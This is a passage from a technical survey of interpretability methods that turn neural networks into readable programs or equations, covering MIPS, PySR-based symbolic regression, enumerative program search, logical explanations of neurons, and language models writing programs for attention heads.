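With the normalisers, the program stores the last five inputs in a row of slots and adds them. Almost no one could work out what the program does from the version produced without them.

This is a flattering example. In Michaud and colleagues' list of successful programs, the one for this task is almost the same tangled code as the version without normalisers. The program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts every input, and at the end subtracts the result from 884. The program for bitwise AND, which could be written as "c and d", keeps two hidden bits and updates one of them with a six-clause formula. All of these programs are correct, but someone still has to work out what some of them mean.

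### What MIPS solved

The benchmark has 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of numbers into another list. MIPS solved a task only if its program was right 100% of the time, and it solved 32. Michaud and colleagues also list which kind of formula search each task called for:

| Formula search | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 |
| Non-linear, over integers | 27 | 5 |
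| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

MIPS's overall success rate of about half depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Thirteen of the 18 linear tasks are closely related: repeating the current number or one of the five before it, summing the last two to seven numbers, and keeping a running total. MIPS usually failed on non-linear integer tasks, where a short program would be the most informative.

Some of those failures may come mostly from limits on the formula search rather than from the networks. The natural formula for the output digit in base 3 addition is (carry + x + y) mod 3. It has seven symbols (three variables, the constant 3 and three operations), but the search stops at six. MIPS failed on all five tasks that involved adding in bases 3 to 7. It also failed to extract a program that finds the largest number so far. Its operations include neither maximum nor division, so it couldn't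 use the usual substitute for maximum, (a + b + |a − b|)/2, either.

Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. It solved 30 tasks, 19 that MIPS also solved and 11 that MIPS did not. MIPS alone solved another 13, and neither solved the remaining 19.

The comparison was rough even then. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts to find a rule from example lists in a prompt, whereas each network trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples. Luck probably mattered too, since GPT-4 Turbo could sum the last four, five, six or seven numbers but not the last two or three. Michaud and colleagues wanted to show that fully automatic extraction is possible, not to beat other ways of writing programs. They claim that MIPS uses no human-written code as training data and so could find algorithms that nobody has thought of. The 62 tasks don't test whether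 it can find new algorithms, because people already knew how to do them all.

### Where the hidden states don't fit

Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways in which MIPS fails. In one, the hidden states almost form a lattice, but noise or non-linearity pushes a few of them to the wrong integer. This happened on the task of computing |current| − |previous|. A person could see the formula in the resulting table despite the occasional wrong entry, but MIPS can't because it accepts only formulas that fit exactly.

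The method succeeded on the similar-looking task |current − previous|. Its program stores the two numbers unchanged and takes the absolute value only at the output, so the hidden states can form a clean lattice. The network for |current| − |previous| has a non-linear update, which probably made its hidden states harder to decode.

The other failure occurs when a network stores information in a continuous variable. MIPS assumes that every network implements a finite-state machine, but the networks that output the most frequent number so far don't fit this assumption. For lists of 0s and 1s, the network has only one hidden number for tracking which digit is more frequent, and its values don't settle into a set of integers. Michaud and colleagues suggest adding decimal variables to the programs, which would make the set of candidate programs much larger.

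Modular addition may be another case where the network's encoding doesn't suit MIPS. MIPS extracted a program for addition modulo 3 but failed for 4 to 8, although the formula (a + b) mod n is short enough. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that other recurrent networks trained on modular addition use an encoding based on a few frequencies, much like the circles in the Clock algorithm. Points on several circles needn't form a lattice, which could explain why MIPS failed, but nobody has shown this.

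### Networks that nobody selected for simplicity

Michaud and colleagues kept only the 62 tasks on which training produced a perfect network, so the results cover only tasks that small recurrent networks can learn completely. This was reasonable for a test of extraction, but it means that MIPS was never tested on a network that made mistakes, where the extracted program can't both solve the task and reproduce the network's behavior, as happened with Omlin and Giles's automata.

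The choice of network matters even more. MIPS trains dozens of networks or more and keeps a small one that works perfectly, so its program describes a network built for extraction. Someone who wants to understand an existing network can't swap it for a smaller one, which may use a different algorithm. An ordinary network also has many more hidden numbers than it needs, and can spread one variable across all of them or store several versions of it.

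*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in 2026, gives some idea of how quickly recurrent networks become hard to understand as they grow. One family of these networks reads a list of decimal numbers and reports the position of the second largest. ARC's researchers think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, but they don't understand one with 432 parameters, which has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

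The researchers worked out part of the network. One neuron holds approximately the largest number before the latest input, and another holds how much the latest input raised that maximum. Three more neurons follow a similar pattern. Most of the other eleven have dense connections that the researchers couldn't interpret. They used the idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one.

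MIPS would have nothing to round here, because a running maximum of decimal numbers forms neither clusters nor a lattice. ARC requires more than a working program. An explanation must predict the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as testing the network on random inputs would. Hilton (2026) still described models of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

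### Language models as decompilers

Code-writing models can now work directly from a network's weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a network that plays a simplified version of the arcade game Breakout. The models could analyse the weights with Python but couldn't run the network. Within about six minutes, each had written a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both identified two hidden units that track the ball's direction and four that predict where it will land. They also wrote matching programs when they weren't told that the network played a game.

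But GPT-6 Astra had written this network weight by weight, from a strategy it had worked out first. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights were non-zero, and the units behaved like on/off switches. Trained networks are usually less tidy. The network also had no memory, so there was no loop to recover.

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own and asked GPT-6 Astra what each network did. It identified where objects appear on the board but missed most of the rules. Its description of a version of Whac-A-Mole had the player collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player has to stop and whack them. In this test it had no tools and couldn't run code, so the gap between the two results isn't entirely due to training.

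A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, modifying or analysing small networks, this time with Python. It solved all 448 problems where the weights alone determine the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved trained networks. Most of these also depended on how a network behaves on real data that GPT-6 Astra couldn't see, so they would be difficult no matter how well it understood the weights.

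Other successors to MIPS focus on making the hidden states discrete. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) converts a recurrent network's hidden states into symbols and uses a lookup table to recover the inputs from the symbols, with perfect accuracy on a simple test network. The method finds recurring patterns but doesn't produce code. *Weights to Code* (2026) trains a transformer whose internal states are discrete from the start, so its programs don't depend on rounding afterwards.

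## How does symbolic regression turn a network component into an equation?

In symbolic regression, researchers record the numbers that enter and leave one component of a network, then search for a short formula that connects them. If the formula then replaces the component, the process is called symbolic distillation. Most networks compute with decimals, and a short formula will rarely match one of their components perfectly, so researchers usually have to trade accuracy against length. The symbolic regression in MIPS, however, accepts only formulas that fit exactly.

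### Evolving a formula

A computer can store a formula as a tree. In 2.1x + 3, the plus sign sits at the top. One of its branches leads to 3 and the other to a multiplication sign, which branches into 2.1 and x. The tree has five nodes, so the formula has a complexity of 5. Users can also make some operations count for more, for example by counting an exponential as three nodes.

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes how PySR, an open-source search program, evolves these trees. PySR starts with several separate populations of formulas. It picks a few formulas at random from one population and compares them on accuracy and simplicity. It usually selects the best one and changes a copy of it. A mutation might turn a plus into a minus, or add or remove a node. A crossover swaps a branch with another good formula. PySR also simplifies formulas, for instance by rewriting x + x +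 x as 3x, and tunes their constants by numerical optimisation. Formulas sometimes move between populations.

By default, PySR evolves 31 populations of 27 formulas each, allows no formula to exceed a complexity of 30, and uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, according to its *API Reference*. Users can add other operations, and the search can find only formulas built from the operations they choose.

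### Choosing one formula from the list

The search produces a Pareto front, a list of formulas in which each is more accurate than all the simpler ones. To pick one, PySR gives each formula j a score based on how much it improves on the next simpler formula in the list:

scoreⱼ = −ln(lossⱼ / lossⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁)

The loss measures the formula's error. Because of the logarithm, halving the error counts the same whether the error was large or small. Dividing by the added complexity means a long extension has to improve the fit more than a short one to get the same score.

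Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained a network on particles that attract each other by an inverse-square law, then fitted formulas to one number inside it. Their paper, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, includes a list of these formulas that illustrates the rule. In the formulas, m₂ is the mass of the particle that exerts the force, Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the two particles, and r is the straight-line distance. The scores are calculated from the errors in the list.

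| Complexity | Formula | Mean error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −184Δy/r² | 913.8 | 0.25 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy/r³ | 160.3 | 0.44 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 131.4 | 0.10 |
| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 69.4 | 0.32 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 42.3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The formula with complexity 12 has the highest score, but it omits Δx and its error is almost nine times that of the formula with complexity 20. By default, PySR now considers only formulas whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest on the list. Only the last two on this list qualify, and PySR picks the one with complexity 20. The formulas with complexity 12 and 20 both contain the inverse-square law, since a displacement divided by r³ is a direction divided by r². But a small change in the selection rule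 can determine whether a real term appears in the answer.

### Splitting the problem

Formula searches become much harder as the number of variables grows. When Cranmer and colleagues gave a search program the raw data for six particles, it returned a meaningless equation that fitted badly.

Their solution was to train a network whose parts could be fitted separately. Suppose the true relationship is z = f(g(x₁) + … + g(x₁₀₀)), with N candidates for f and N for g. A search that has only the values of x and z must test the candidates in pairs, which makes N² combinations. A trained network with the same structure also supplies the values that pass from g to f, so the search can fit each function separately and test only 2N candidates. With a billion candidates for each function, the total falls from 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10⁹.

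A graph network has this kind of structure. One small network, the message function, turns the properties of each pair of particles into a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages each particle receives. Another small network, the node function, uses that sum and the particle's own properties to predict its acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, because pairs of particles exert forces on each other, the forces on each particle add up, and the total divided by the particle's mass gives its acceleration.

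Cranmer and colleagues trained the network only on accelerations, without requiring it to use forces as messages. They give a rough argument for why it should do so. The argument ignores mass and assumes that the predictions are perfect for any number of particles. With one neighbour, the node function v must turn a single message into a single force. With two neighbours, it must turn the sum of two messages into the sum of two forces, so v(e₁ + e₂) = v(e₁) + v(e₂). The node function is therefore linear in the messages. If a message has exactly as many numbers as a force has directions, v can also be inverted, and each message must be the true force in rotated or stretched coordinates. Longer messages could encode the force in other ways.

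They tested this with four ways of training. The standard network had 100 numbers per message. The bottleneck network had only two or three, to match the dimensions of the simulated space. The other two kept 100 numbers but penalised the network for using them, either by their size (L1) or by how far they departed from random noise (KL). Cranmer and colleagues then tried to recover four force laws, each in two and three dimensions:

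| Training | Error in predicted acceleration, 2D springs | Match between messages and true forces, 2D springs (R²) | Force laws recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.047 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 0.046 | 1.00 | 8 |
| L1 | 0.045 | 1.00 | 6 |
| KL | 1.7 | 0.88 | 4 |

The standard network predicted the springs as well as the bottleneck network did, but its most active message numbers were almost unrelated to the forces. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee that a search will find the law inside a network. The bottleneck worked every time, but the researchers had to know how many numbers the answer needed.

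For the 2D springs, the L1 network gave this formula for one message number:

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Ignoring rounding and the tiny constant, this is (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). It is zero when r = 1 and changes sign there, as the force from a spring with a natural length of 1 should. When applied to a standard network trained on a 1/r force in three dimensions, however, the search returned a formula that depends on whether one particle is above or below the other, which has no physical meaning.

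### A new formula for dark matter

The same method produced a formula that nobody had written down before. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how dense the matter around a halo is from the other halos nearby. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network with the L1 penalty on a simulation of 215,854 halos. Only one of the 100 message numbers ended up carrying information. They fitted a formula to it and another to the node function, then combined the two:

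δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, Mᵢ and Mⱼ are halo masses, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the C's are constants. The mean error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. The new formula has seven fitted constants and the old one has three, so some improvement was to be expected. The fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, which makes a neighbour's influence drop very sharply beyond a certain distance. The handmade formula has a similar feature, since it counts only the mass within a fixed radius.

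To test how well the formula generalises, the researchers repeated the whole procedure without the densest 20% of halos. The search returned a formula of the same form. On the halos used for training, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the excluded dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, but the formula's rose only to 0.089.

This is useful for cosmology, but the formula isn't an accurate description of the network, because the two give different answers on dense halos. Cranmer and colleagues had also refitted the constants to the simulation data, so only the form of the formula came from the network. Omlin and Giles's automata also differed from the networks they came from, because they classified strings better.

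Noise limits what this method can recover. In *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a network was trained on data from simulated students whose skills improved according to known formulas. With little noise, symbolic regression recovered the formulas. With more noise, it began to confuse power laws with exponentials, and at the highest noise level it identified the right variables but not how they were related.

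### Applying the method to any component

SymTorch, the software that Tan and colleagues built around PySR, can record and fit any component of a network written in PyTorch, a standard programming library. It can also replace the component with the formula and continue training the rest of the network.

Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiments in two dimensions, with two message numbers for each of four force laws. They added a training method that gradually removes the message numbers that vary least. Both this method and the bottleneck gave the correct form of the law for all eight message numbers, although a few of the formulas had a small extra constant or left out a direction. Standard networks gave the correct form for four of the eight, but for none in the earlier study.

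The formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² laws don't contain the mass of the particle that receives the message. The force on that particle is proportional to its mass, but its acceleration isn't, because the mass cancels out. A network can compute forces in its messages and divide by mass later, or it can compute accelerations in the messages from the start, as these networks did. Both versions make the same predictions, so the formula for one component depends partly on which version the network learned.

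In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained networks on ten data points from systems such as a cooling rod, and penalised them for violating the differential equation that governs the system. For the rod, the true temperature was sin(πx) · e^(−1.974t), and the search returned sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t). It did equally well on a travelling wave. For a damped oscillator, it found the right form but missed a small shift in timing. The fits are impressive for so little data, but the researchers had supplied the governing equations, so the search found solutions to known laws rather than the laws themselves.

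A test with the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions, was harder because the network's input was ten numbers that mixed the three variables. The network had to compress the ten back to three and predict how they change. The extracted equations don't look like Lorenz's, partly because the network learned its own coordinates, but their solutions trace the same two-lobed shape. Their squared error was about twice the network's on the training trajectory but much lower than the network's across 200 new ones, so the equations generalised better than the network, as they did with dark matter.

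When a model is too complicated for one formula, SymTorch can fit a formula that holds only near a chosen input. Tan and colleagues did this at five inputs for a network that predicts California house prices, and got five different formulas.

### Formulas for language models

Tan and colleagues also looked for formulas in the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They asked it to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert temperatures and count the 1s in a short string, then fitted formulas to its answers. The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but the selection rule always preferred a more complicated one. For multiplication, it chose

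x₁ · (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin(x₀)))

This is the correct product plus an error term. Tan and colleagues interpret such terms as systematic biases in the model's arithmetic. That seems doubtful here, because sin(x₀) repeats about every six integers, which would be odd in a multiplication procedure. The term may just fit scattered mistakes. Since the data consisted only of questions and answers, the formula can't show how the model computes its answers internally.

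Their largest experiment did use a language model's internals. A transformer's layers contain blocks called MLPs, which transform the activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, each MLP takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. That is far too many for symbolic regression, so Tan and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. They kept 32 directions for the input and 8 for the output, then replaced each MLP with eight formulas.

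They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actual next token. The unmodified model scored 10.79. They fitted formulas to all 28 layers and replaced layers one by one, starting with those where the formulas did the least harm. One control kept the original MLP but compressed its input and output in the same way, and the other removed the MLP.

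| Layers changed | Added perplexity, formulas | Added perplexity, compression only | Added perplexity, MLP removed | Speed gain with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 12.6% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |

For up to three layers, the formulas and compression alone lowered quality by almost the same amount. Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from reducing the number of dimensions, and that the formulas add little. With more layers, the formulas did better than the original MLPs did on compressed data, so they can't simply be reproducing what those MLPs do.

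Removing one MLP added 0.57 to the perplexity, and replacing it with formulas added 0.44. When one to seven layers were replaced, the formulas prevented only a fifth to a third of the increase that removal caused. The formulas therefore miss most of what these MLPs contribute, even though the layers were chosen because formulas worked best there. In the model's second layer, compression alone added 4.8 to the perplexity, but the formulas added 1,982.

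The method has some promise as a way to make models faster. Replacing seven layers also saved 19% of the memory. Tan and colleagues' measurements support the claim that no model of similar size beats their versions with one to four replaced layers on both speed and perplexity. They make this claim for up to seven layers, but the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct matched the perplexity of the version with five replaced layers (14.21) and was faster, at 6,048 tokens per second compared with 5,302. It beat the versions with six and seven replaced layers on both measures.

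The formulas are hard to use as explanations because each variable is a weighted mixture of 1,536 activations, and nobody has worked out what the mixtures mean. An equation is readable only if its variables have a known meaning, as they did in the particle networks, where they were masses and distances.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very well even for solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force at each point of an orbit. The predicted forces were poor, and symbolic regression turned them into nonsensical laws of gravity. The law also changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

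The formula search probably did not cause the error. Cranmer and colleagues used the same kind of search to recover the inverse-square law from their networks, and the forces predicted by Vafa's network were already wrong before anyone fitted a formula to them.

The evidence is more open to question. Vafa and colleagues fitted their formulas to outputs that the transformer learned to produce in later training, not to the activations it uses to predict orbits. They did this because how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new data can show what it has learned about the world. Their result is good evidence that the transformer had no Newtonian mechanics it could readily apply to a new task, but much weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits. Kepler predicted orbits using ellipses, without a concept of gravitational force. If a network does the same, a search for its force law will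 still return some formula, much as with the Clock and the Pizza.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem to how the transformer was trained. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The transformer therefore started training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from its internal representations of the tokens, a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. It is hard for a network to compute a force that depends on distances if it can't represent those distances accurately.

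Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With a long history of positions to work from, these transformers fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, they developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. Two positions are enough in principle, because for a short time step Δt

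next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A transformer that sees just these positions has to work out the acceleration in some form, whereas one with a long history can continue the curve.

So the main cause was what the network had learned, which depended on the training setup. The changing formulas were wrong about gravity, but they may have been informative, because a network that relies on different shortcuts in different situations has no single law to find. Cranmer's graph networks could learn a single law much more easily, because they were designed to add up the effects of pairs of particles and were trained on accelerations.

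### Formulas that control machines

Engineers may want a formula because a short equation is easier to inspect than a network before it controls a machine. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) studied two standard problems, swinging a pendulum upright and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. They trained a network by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, then used PySR to fit formulas to its actions in situations recorded during training. The formulas didn't perform well enough at first, so the researchers adjusted the constants to increase the reward directly.

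The resulting formulas earned about as much reward on average as the networks. But from some starting positions, the pendulum or pole kept moving the wrong way for a very long time, and sometimes repeated the same motion forever. To rule out rounding errors as the cause, Cyranka and colleagues proved that these motions exist, using arithmetic that replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain the true value. The proofs apply to the simulated systems, including versions with a different time step from the one used in training.

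An average over many attempts can hide such failures if few attempts start in states that lead to them. An attacker who knows those states could steer a machine into them. Cyranka and colleagues also proved that one of the full-size networks had an endlessly repeating motion, so the problem isn't limited to formulas. But bad motions were much more common with the formulas than with the full-size networks or small networks trained to imitate them.

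## How are candidate programs searched for by enumeration and by language models?

PySR evolves formulas by changing them at random, so it may never try the best one. Listing every candidate, starting with the simplest, would avoid this, but even a tiny language contains far too many programs to list.

### Counting the programs in a tiny language

*Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (Barke, Peleg and Polikarpova, 2020) uses a small language for editing text. The language has four basic expressions (the input, the empty string, "<" and ">") and two operations. concat(s, t) joins two strings, and replace(s, t, u) replaces the first occurrence of t in s with u. The four expressions give 4² = 16 ways to fill in concat and 4³ = 64 ways to fill in replace, so there are 80 programs with one operation, each of which can become part of a larger program.

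| Levels of nesting | New programs | Programs kept after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 80 | 15 |
| 2 | 599,680 | 1,023 |
| 3 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 30 million |

The last column shows the effect of bottom-up enumeration, which builds larger programs out of smaller ones it has stored. It runs each new program on the example inputs and discards it if a stored program gives the same outputs. For instance, it discards a program that joins the input to the empty string, because the result is the same as the input. Discarded programs are never used to build larger ones, so the reduction in the number of programs compounds at each larger size.

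*EcoSearch* (2024) explains why this pruning loses no solutions. A program's outputs on the examples depend only on the outputs of its parts, so they stay the same when a part is replaced with an equally simple one that has the same outputs on those examples. But the two parts may differ on other inputs. MIT CSAIL's *Lecture 3* treats such differences as irrelevant, which is reasonable when only the examples matter. When the target is a network, the examples are only a sample of its behaviour, and the search may discard the right program because a wrong one matches it on that sample. The lecture also warns that bottom-up enumeration is bad at finding constants.

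The order in which a search tries programs affects how quickly it finds a solution, too. Barke and colleagues searched for a program that removes angle brackets from two example strings. The shortest solution has three levels of nesting but only ten symbols. A search ordered by nesting hadn't found it after 20 minutes, while a search ordered by number of symbols found it in one second. With a third example, the shortest solution grew to 19 symbols, and the search ordered by number of symbols failed as well.

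The tool Probe learns as it searches. When a program solves some of the examples, Probe gives the operations in that program a higher probability and tries them sooner. It solved 91 of 140 benchmark problems within ten minutes, compared with 44 for unguided search. An established tool, CVC4, solved more, but its programs were nine times as long on average. On the few problems with extra data, CVC4's programs were right for 68% of new inputs, while Probe's were right for all.

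### Logical formulas for neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, applied this kind of search to a network that recognises scenes in photographs. For each of 512 neurons, they marked the parts of the images where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They also had images labelled for 1,105 concepts, such as objects and colours. For each neuron, they looked for a combination of these concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that covers the same parts of the images as the neuron. They scored each combination by intersection over union (IoU), the area that both the combination and the neuron cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

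La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, calculate that there are 3ⁿ⁻¹ × 1105 × 1104 × … candidates with n concepts, because each new concept can be attached in three ways. This gives 3.7 million candidates for two concepts, 12 billion for three and about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten, although some are equivalent.

Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length. To find the next ten, it extends each of them with every concept and scores the roughly 33,000 results. For one neuron, this produced "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". For another, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Formulas of three and ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.12 and 0.17, and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

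Across all the neurons, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 when formulas were limited to one concept to 0.099 when they could use up to ten. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the higher limit still allows short formulas. At 0.099, the formula and the neuron share only about a tenth of the area they cover between them. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

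One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas think the neuron detects vertical rails, but the dataset has no label for these, so the search could only list objects that have them. The formulas were still useful beyond the data they were fitted to, because the researchers could use them to choose image patches or words that, when pasted into an input, changed the answers of this network and of a language network in predictable ways.

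Beam search can also miss the best formula when one of its parts scores badly alone. La Rosa and Gilpin calculate limits on how good each partial formula could become and discard those that can't lead to the best one, which guarantees finding the best allowed formula. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of beam search's explanations weren't the best.

### Asking a language model for the program

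In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model propose candidate programs for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The programs could use ordinary Python. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 across the tokens it can draw on. A text of n tokens therefore gives an n × n table of weights, called an attention pattern.

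The researchers recorded each head's patterns on simple children's stories and summarised the strongest weights in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. For one GPT-2 head, the prompt listed words such as "me" and "everywhere", each of which gave almost all its weight to itself. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a Python function to predict the whole table of weights from the text, without the network's activations. The function could use standard software for analysing grammar.

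The score compares the real table A with the predicted table Â:

IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Suppose a token gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0. The smaller values in each pair add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the IoU is 0.54, even though 70% of the program's weight matches the token's. An IoU of 0.69 means that about 82% of the weight matches.

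Claude then saw the examples where its program did best and worst, and had one chance to revise it. The researchers kept whichever version scored higher on new text. They ended up with 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150. Finally, they tested each head against all the programs written for its model and chose the best:

| Model | Heads | Mean IoU, best program | Mean IoU, program written for the head | Heads whose best program was written for another head |
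|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 144 | 69% | 46% | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 28% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | not measured | not measured |

The programs fitted the fourth model, BERT, poorly, perhaps because its tokens can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Hayes and colleagues' appendix gives lower means for the best programs, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, so the exact figures are uncertain.

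A high IoU doesn't show that a program captures what affects the model's predictions, so Hayes and colleagues replaced the real tables with the programs' tables while the model ran. The model's own weights still determined what information each head copied. They replaced the best-fitting heads first. Replacing a quarter of all heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across the three models in the table. When they used programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that mostly attends to the first token, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5–10% of heads.

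### Programs written for other heads

Of TinyLlama's 704 heads, about one was best matched by the program written for it, which is what assigning the 704 programs at random would produce. For GPT-2, the figure was about six of 144 heads.

This is a strict test, because many of the programs are similar and tiny differences can decide which one scores best. But TinyLlama's own programs did much worse than the best ones, with a mean IoU 39 percentage points lower. So most of the success came from a large collection of programs and a good way to score them, and rather little came from Claude's analysis of the particular head.

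A program can still accurately describe a head it wasn't written for, but only its score on that head is evidence that it does. Details such as its comments and special rules for punctuation were meant to explain something else, and many of them may not affect the new head's score. A program that scores best on many heads also can't explain how those heads differ. Hayes and colleagues found that a few recurring programs dominate in Llama-3B, and note that heads with the same kind of program can differ substantially.

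### Heads that the model barely needs

In another control, Hayes and colleagues deleted the heads instead of replacing them with programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than replacement did at every level they tested. In TinyLlama, the two showed no visible difference until about a quarter of the heads were gone.

Hayes and colleagues think that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks, which put nearly all their weight on the first token and contribute very little. An "attend to the first token" program fits such a head well, and replacing the head with it does no harm. But this isn't evidence that the program captures something the model uses, because removing the head does no harm either. This also helps explain why programs from the wrong category did more harm than deleting the heads. They probably made idle heads copy information they don't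 normally copy.

For the same reason, the question-answering results are weaker evidence than they seem. Replacing 30–40% of the heads with programs did not significantly lower scores in any of the four models, which Hayes and colleagues take to mean that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the heads instead gave nearly the same scores until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are much better evidence, because in those tests the programs clearly preserved something that deletion destroyed.

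### What a language model's training adds

A language model is trained on a huge amount of code, so it can propose in one step a program that enumeration would take far too long to reach. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that turns 4 into [2, 2], 12 into [2, 2, 3] and 30 into [2, 3, 5]. Someone who knows mathematics will recognise the outputs as prime factors at once. The program that computes them needs two nested loops, but it is very familiar.

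On their benchmark of such puzzles, a language model that answered directly solved 32%, compared with 15% for an older method of building programs from examples. The main risk was that the model would write a lookup table of the examples, which fails on any other input. Dong and colleagues reached 59% by having the model improve its programs over many rounds. It started with easy examples, tried the simplest changes first and was given the cases that still failed. The scoring penalised long programs and copied answers.

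Language models don't always beat traditional search. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, compared language models with specialised tools on four kinds of formally specified problem. The tools solved more problems than a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen and did about as well as GPT-5 or better, in less time. GPT-5 had only one attempt at each problem, and there are now much stronger models.

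A language model may also recognise a program that it couldn't have invented. Goworek and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't write a strong Breakout network, but could translate an unusually tidy one written by GPT-6 Astra into code that matched the network in every game state.

### What the training hides

The same knowledge can produce a plausible answer that isn't based on the network. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. Claude found the attention head that copies earlier text in all 15 runs. But when asked what the model had been trained on, it answered "English" in all 15. It correctly identified all ten untrained networks, so it wasn't simply ignoring the weights. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structures it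 recognises, such as copying heads, but guesses a common kind of training data when asked what a model was trained on.

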